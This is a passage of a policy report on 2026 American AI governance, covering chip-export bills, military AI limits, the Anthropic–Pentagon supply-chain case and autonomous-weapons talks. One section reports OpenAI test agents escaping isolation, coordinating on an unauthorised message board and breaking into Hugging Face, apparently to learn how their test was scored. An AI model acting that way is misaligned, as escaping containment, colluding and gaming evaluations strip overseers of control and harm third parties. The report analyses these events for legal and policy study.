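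The final text was not public by December 4, and accounts of the OVERWATCH Act differ. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, the best chip the administration has let Nvidia sell to China, so Eastland's version would still allow H200 sales. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments.

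The first version of the OVERWATCH Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, which Congress could then have blocked by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January. However, a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale the president wanted. Under a ban written into law, the president would instead have to persuade Congress to lift it.

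The Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing power can already bind operators of foreign data centres as well as exporters. An operator that already has the chips can need a licence if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department require licences for remote access itself when that access could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. A statute would also be harder to undo than the November rule, which a later administration could withdraw without asking Congress.

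Opposition from the industry weakened during the autumn. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had been accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. The leaders of both parties in the House backed chip restrictions in the defence bill, although the version the House had passed in July contained nothing comparable.

The affair also caused conflict between committees. House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of the interviews with Huang on December 1 and 2. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats had no part in the decision. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular intelligence briefings made its members "uniquely positioned" to ask how the chips reached China. In his statement, quoted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix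 and Jackson, 2026), he blamed the committee's Republican chairman for the exclusion.

Opponents of the measures have practical objections. An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible, though on November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location-tracking software. The MATCH Act would apply to companies in allied countries, including ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the bill by replacing a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

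The effect on safety is less clear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions, so controls that slow Chinese developers could make American ones more careful. But none of the three measures requires American developers to use the extra time for precautions. The controls could also worsen the security dilemma if China responds by speeding up its own chip industry.

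### Limits on the armed forces

The same defence bill may contain the first detailed American law on military AI. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and on June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite this one. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would put much of the directive into law.

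*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Those who buy and test the weapons would have to show that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The department would also keep a register of failures and near misses. No AI could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

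The draft supports military AI in other respects. It tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and leaves the military free to use AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Most of its limits come from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Their bill was one of six military AI bills that Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* compares. The table lists the most distinctive requirements of each.

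| Bill | Sponsors | Demands on commanders and operators | Demands on buyers and testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI in Defense | Coons and Reed (Democrats) | More human judgment where the risk to life is greater | Testing throughout a system's life |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations | Schiff (Democrat) | A clear chain of command; checking outputs against the law of war | Tests with a realistic civilian presence |
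| AI Guardrails | Slotkin (Democrat) | Three banned uses, including nuclear launch | Proof that a system errs no more often than trained people |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI | Gillibrand (Democrat) | Written approval from a top official for the riskiest uses; human review of uncertain outputs | Realistic tests before approval |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility | Kelly (Democrat) | Training to understand the situation in which a weapon operates | Designs that help operators understand the system |
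| Warfighter AI Readiness | Kelly (Democrat) and Cotton (Republican) | None directly | A study of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills |

In early trials, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI software for finding targets, identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. A weapon with those results would have failed Elissa Slotkin's test of error rates, because it would have been wrong two and a half times as often as people. Passing the test might mean less if people and machines fail in different conditions. In snow, for example, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%.

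Almost all the bills rely on human judgment as the main safeguard, but Just Security notes that none fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time an operator needs to exercise it. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Several teams can work in parallel, but an officer who approves a machine's suggestions at close to that pace may satisfy the wording of these bills while exercising little judgment.

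The main argument against limits is that they cause delay. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a conference on December 5 that the military "cannot accept the bare minimum without risking future defeat", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Hegseth was asking for money, but the same reasoning counts against every extra test and approval. The sponsors of the Senate text partly agree. A summary from the Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), warns that failing to match China and Russia could mean losing a decisive advantage, but argues that speed must be accompanied by care.

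Some arms control advocates told Responsible Statecraft that workarounds could make the bills ineffective. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, for example, would not restrict semi-autonomous systems or systems with so-called defensive purposes, and an army can describe many weapons as defensive. The testing requirements also depend on having staff to carry them out, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

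It is unclear whether the limits will survive the negotiations. The House version mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own directive. Both versions provide for tracking AI failures. The House bill does so through an incident programme backed by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). Negotiators should find it easier to agree on tracking failures than on rules for commanders.

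Jacobs has also worked on a separate bill that covers incident reporting for civilian AI, the SAFE AI Act. She published an outline of it on November 19 with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill covers companies that develop frontier models and does not limit military use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists its main elements as safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, with states free to go further. If both measures passed, a failure of the same model might have to be reported to the Pentagon if it happened while soldiers were using it, and to a civilian regulator if it happened at the developer.

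### A spy agency as safety reviewer

The American AI Security Act would give an intelligence agency a safety task. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, access to a model before releasing it or a substantially changed version. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

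The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it had carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would prevent an overworked agency from blocking a release by doing nothing, but it might let a dangerous model through. The voluntary scheme in Trump's June executive order also gives the government up to 30 days with a model, but the order authorises no mandatory licence.

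Gottheimer argues for using a government agency because private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. An NSA analyst can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of what foreign hackers can already do. A national security bill may also appeal to members of Congress who would reject one about extinction, and this one has a sponsor from each party.

Treating safety as a security matter also narrows it. The review covers dangerous knowledge and hacking, which are only part of existential risk, and as MeriTalk describes it, it doesn't check whether a model resists shutdown. Because the review comes before release, it would not have stopped the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. Outside researchers could not easily check a classified finding that a model was safe. The agency would also have mixed motives, because a model that finds unknown software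 flaws endangers the public but is useful to a service that breaks into foreign networks. The House sent the bill to both the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, so treating safety as a security matter did not avoid split jurisdiction.

### Proposals for an AI committee

Several members want one committee to handle AI as a whole. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject outside its permanent committee system (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado senator, made the same proposal in a November 19 letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader, arguing that the Senate needed a body with the resources to keep pace with the technology. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

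Leaders of the existing committees have been unenthusiastic about a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, said taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Lau and colleagues cite a report by the news site Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Much of a chair's influence comes from deciding which bills move, and a new panel with the power to write laws would take some of that away. The chairs' better argument is that their staff are already drafting bills and another panel could slow that work.

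A panel that cannot write legislation is easier to create but achieves less. The House set up a 24-member AI task force in 2024, which GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024) noted would not write legislation. The task force produced a report, and by February 2025 Obernolte, one of its leaders, was asking for a select committee. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI in 2023, which led to a document recommending at least $32 billion in spending. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the document contained little about safeguards. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of several bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the need for them.

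Van Hollen's plan tried to avoid both problems. The standing committees would have kept the urgent bills while the joint panel developed proposals that crossed their boundaries. He also endorsed a faster route to the Senate floor for bills with bipartisan committee support. Bills on that route would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, more than the 60 an ordinary bill needs, so it would mainly help measures that few senators oppose. Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on December 1, and he has not taken a position on a new committee.

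The European Parliament has tried both a study panel and joint work by two committees to handle AI. In 2020 it created a special committee, which could hold hearings and write a report but could not amend laws. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the permanent committees disagreed until December about which of them should lead. Parliament's leaders then gave the Act jointly to the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties, which negotiated a single text and voted on it together. Dragoș Tudorache, who had chaired the special committee, became one of the two lead negotiators, so the negotiations could draw on the earlier study.

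A similar arrangement would be harder in Washington. The two European committees worked from a single Commission proposal, while Congress has dozens of competing bills and no one with the authority to choose among them. The Commission's proposal also left out armies, so the committees never had to settle rules for them.

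## Disputes and incidents that involved several problems at once

While Congress argued over which committees should handle AI, officials and judges had to deal with the disputes of 2026 using laws written for other purposes. The Pentagon applied a law on supply-chain tampering to a company that insisted on safety limits in its contract. The Commerce Department's export controls shut off two models for Americans at home. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, California sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents.

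Case reports like these can prove that something is possible, but they can't show how often it would happen. These cases also concern just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in a single year.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

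That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on lethal weapons that operate without people. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run such weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

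Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded in January 2026 by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. The strategy document, quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, applies the argument from the AI race to the military's own suppliers, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials had begun to ask whether they could rely on the model.

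On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the Pentagon's chief negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

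### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon keep a supplier's technology out of its systems. The laws define a supply-chain risk in nearly the same words, and the lawsuits depended largely on the few words that differ.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on attacks on Pentagon networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
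| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none, but the Pentagon must notify Congress | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
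| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit), as the statute requires |
| Result so far | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two judges to one |

Under either law, the Pentagon must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

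### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence showed that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what soldiers type into it. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government backed away from most of its argument and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

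Officials then argued that the government could not trust Anthropic, because the company had become hostile in the press and might secretly train its own moral views into a future model. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was an adversary planning sabotage. The government was also still discussing uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model, which would be odd if officials feared the company.

Lin held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that they had exceeded their authority under section 3252, which lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems but does not let it forbid contractors from working with that supplier on unrelated projects. The government conceded procedural errors. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and wrote that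 it was free to choose its own suppliers.

The government's best reply on free speech was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin pointed out that the limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. The posts announcing the measures also attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology".

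### The ruling in Washington

The government fared better from the start in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

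In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" how the model works. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the company's motives don't matter because Section 4713 does not mention an adversary.

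The majority also thought the Pentagon had reason to worry. Claude had refused some requests from Centers for Disease Control and Prevention staff in 2025, and the question about the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

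This evidence is rather thin. The health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one Anthropic makes for national security users, and Anthropic fixed the problem. But even rare refusals are a real concern for a general who has to plan around them, and the military can't wait until combat to find out whether a model will refuse. The majority held that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing every system that used it.

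The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion from Lin on free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had worked with it through years of public advocacy on AI safety. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports the majority's view that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the decision.

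The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The courts interpreted different statutes and judged different measures, and Katsas thought Lin's reading of section 3252 was reasonable. Lin's case included a government-wide ban and a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, both of which are hard to explain as precautions against a model failing in battle. The D.C. Circuit only had to decide whether the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own supply chain, and an ordinary motive for that is easier to believe. The courts do disagree about why Hegseth acted, and only a higher court or the full D.C. Circuit can reconcile their accounts.

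### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would limit "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

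The majority's reading of "any person" is the plainer one, since Congress could have written "adversary" again in 2018 and did not. But it has few obvious limits. National Law Review's analysis gives the example of an online software service that cuts off customers who don't pay, which could count as denying the government access. A secretary could then designate many ordinary products as supply-chain risks.

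The ruling creates a problem for AI safety. Developers train models to refuse help with biological weapons and try to make these refusals hard to undo. On the majority's reading, such training also manipulates the product, and the case for exclusion gets stronger as the training becomes more reliable. The Pentagon is unlikely to object to a ban on bioweapons advice, so the risk is mostly to limits that officials dislike.

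During the May hearing, Katsas and Rao also suggested that AI's unpredictability might by itself justify the designation. Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits every large language model. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. If the concern was opacity, replacing Anthropic with these companies would not have resolved it.

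On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the designation would deny the government advanced AI while it competes with China, and that no company could keep a safety promise if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a designation.

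According to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026), a Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

Courts seldom grant requests for rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks this one has better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample to predict from.

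### What the Anthropic dispute changed

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects the company's other federal business. The Pentagon's ban was incomplete in mid-October because the department had not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

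Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Harris and Cho report that its annual revenue rate still rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because the company might have grown faster without the dispute. A smaller supplier with mostly military customers might not have survived, and would have had more reason to give in.

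The dispute did not settle whether AI should run weapons or watch citizens. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to other companies, and the law on both uses stayed the same. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls contract limits like Anthropic's "reverse regulation", in which private firms set conditions for public institutions. This is a good objection because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can impose a limit can also drop it under commercial pressure. But it is also an argument for legislation, and Congress had passed no law on either use of AI when the dispute began. The limits on autonomous weapons in this year's Senate defence bill would put into law some of what Anthropic sought by contract.

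The dispute shows that the government can use a supply-chain law against a developer's publicly stated safety limits, at least while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. It is weak evidence that other developers will remove their safeguards. Employees of rival companies and former officials predict that developers will hesitate to set limits, but nobody has yet counted the contracts or policies that changed as a result. The case is also unusual because the two sides are openly hostile.

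### Eighteen days of export controls

Three months after the Pentagon acted because Claude might refuse too much, the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models because their safeguards might be too weak. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. On June 12, the department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreigners, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone, including Americans.

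Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department imposed the controls because it feared use by foreign military intelligence. Officials also knew of a weakness in the safeguards. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

The case for the order is that officials had to act quickly. Anyone with an account can use a public model, so a foreign hacker could have exploited the weakness while officials prepared a hearing. The voluntary testing scheme that Trump had created ten days earlier gave officials no power to stop a release.

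Critics mostly attacked how the government used its power. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, conceded that enforcement sometimes requires secrecy but argued that secrecy conflicts with the rule of law when an order may deny millions of people a technology. It also complained that almost nobody had foreseen the controls, although a few scholars had warned that export law could be used this way. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", partly because an export law had stopped Americans from using an American model at home.

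Some commentators thought Anthropic had got what it wanted. SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, pointed to an essay Amodei had published a few days earlier calling for government power to block dangerous models. But Amodei's proposal would have tied this power to third-party assessments and limited it to four specific risks. Export law requires no such assessment. It also restricts who may have a technology, whereas a safety law would address the danger of anyone having it, including American criminals who could exploit a failure in a model's safeguards.

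The episode also gave AI companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards, to avoid export controls, while the Pentagon's position gave those seeking military contracts a reason to let the customer decide. Anthropic had partly managed both by giving national security agencies their own version of Claude, but this works only as long as the Pentagon accepts the limits that remain.

The June order shows that the government can take a frontier model off the market quickly without a safety statute. The order's legal basis is uncertain, and it might not have survived a full legal challenge. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the order kept a foreign service from using the models. Eighteen days is too short to reveal any effect on the race with China. A withdrawn model still exists on its developer's computers, so export controls do little about loss of control inside a laboratory.

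### The break-in at Hugging Face

A few weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, while testing their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

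No American law clearly covered this. SB 53 might not cover an escape that hurt nobody, and federal bills that would go further had not passed. The main federal computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, so it is hard to apply when software does so without being told to.

The FTC could act because it has the power to pursue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any industry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed its demands for documents in October, as part of an inquiry it had begun in the summer. The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and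 from people at other AI companies.

A company deceives consumers if it makes misleading claims that matter to their choices, for example by promising that it isolates dangerous tests when it does not. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An escape from a test could meet that definition if it exposed people's data. But the people at risk may never have used the developer's products, so consumer protection law is an indirect way to regulate what happens in its laboratory.

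The rule on deception is also a limited safety rule because it applies only to companies that make claims. A developer that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the FTC more to check than one that publishes none. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety plan.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's central claim is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In many accident cases, judges decide what a company should have foreseen, so they can consider this claim without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

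Both sides have arguments on foreseeability. Researchers had described AI systems escaping human control long before July, and a test of hacking skills is an obvious place to expect an escape attempt. OpenAI could answer that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate like this, and that developers must run such tests to find out what their models can do. If the state wins, companies will have a reason to isolate their tests better, but they might also run fewer of them.

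No court has yet ruled on the suit, and the FTC has announced no findings. European regulators are asking about the same break-in under the AI Act, so OpenAI has to explain it to at least three authorities that apply different rules. Anthropic is fighting a designation it received because of its limits on military use, while federal investigators ask whether its safeguards are good enough. It has warned that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

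The break-in shows that older laws can apply to a loss of control after it has happened. They could apply here because the agents were stopped, the victim was a known company, and the developer was still there to answer questions and pay damages. The case is little evidence of whether such laws would work against the danger that worries researchers most, in which people could not regain control and a lawsuit would come too late.

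| Case | Problem officials acted on | Tool and its usual purpose | Side effects on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Military use: a supplier's limits on weapons and surveillance | Supply-chain laws, meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems | Developers may hesitate to set safety limits; the military loses a leading American supplier during its rivalry with China; surveillance of Americans remains without new rules |
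| Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | International competition: use by foreign intelligence services | Export controls, meant to govern technology going abroad | Americans lost access, including organisations defending their networks; the risk inside the laboratory stayed the same |
| Hugging Face break-in | Existential risk, in a mild form: agents acting outside their developer's control | Consumer protection and a state lawsuit, mostly used for harm to customers and the public | Developers have a reason to isolate tests, but perhaps also to test less or promise less; the same regulators have less time for ordinary consumer harm |

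## International negotiations on military and civilian AI

American regulators can act against American companies, and the EU can fine anyone who sells AI there, but neither can make a foreign army accept a rule. That takes an agreement between states, which discuss AI in several settings. Diplomats in Geneva discuss autonomous weapons, while UN bodies deal with civilian AI. One series of summits covers military AI, and an unrelated series covers AI in general. The United States and China also talk directly. Each setting has its own members and its own way of making decisions.

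### The weapons talks in Geneva

Most states that want rules on autonomous weapons would like to add a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Because its members decide by consensus, a single state that dislikes a text can threaten to object until the others weaken it enough.

In 2023 members asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair turned the discussions into a "rolling text", which delegates revised at each session. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

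Many of these states favour banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban two kinds. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, these are unpredictable weapons, whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, and weapons that target people directly. A drone that searches a town for soldiers would fall under the second ban. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably remain legal, but with limits on where, when and against what its crew could use it.

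Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November 2026 review conference, described the task differently, saying the coming work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing humanitarian law and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). This could lead to a much shorter list of bans than the ICRC's. A weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal to use in a town, but existing law might allow one that reliably recognises soldiers, which the ICRC would ban.

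### Who wanted a treaty

Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries backed rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

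Opponents of new rules on autonomous weapons argue that the law of war already applies to them and is enough. In early October the United States proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding document, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted a binding one within a year. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of these weapons want more freedom to build them.

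The law of war applies to military AI, but it doesn't specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, and most of the disagreement among states is about this.

China's position is less clear. It says it would support a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that she thinks the ambiguity is deliberate. It lets China side with the majority in principle without accepting any limit now.

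### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the five-day conference. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was using procedure to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. Procedural disputes also prevented the members from reviewing how well states comply with the convention's existing protocols.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal to negotiate a treaty changed over the week.

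| Time | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding |
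| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors, but Thöni confirmed that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, says that the United States helped to weaken the text and that Russia held out longest. Russia's chief delegate reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

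### What the two-year mandate promises

Under the mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The new mandate is some progress on the 2023 one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument rather than the instrument itself.

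However, the members have not promised to include any bans or to finish by 2028. The group decides by consensus, so the states that weakened the mandate can also block a recommendation they dislike. A later meeting of the convention would also have to adopt any protocol by consensus.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. They may have resisted because a treaty can put pressure on states that never join it, by stigmatizing a weapon and changing what courts and allies consider lawful.

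The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. States did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after they had agreed only on weaker limits within the convention. The landmine treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would probably be stricter than anything the convention can produce, but it would not bind the armies that have the most advanced of these weapons.

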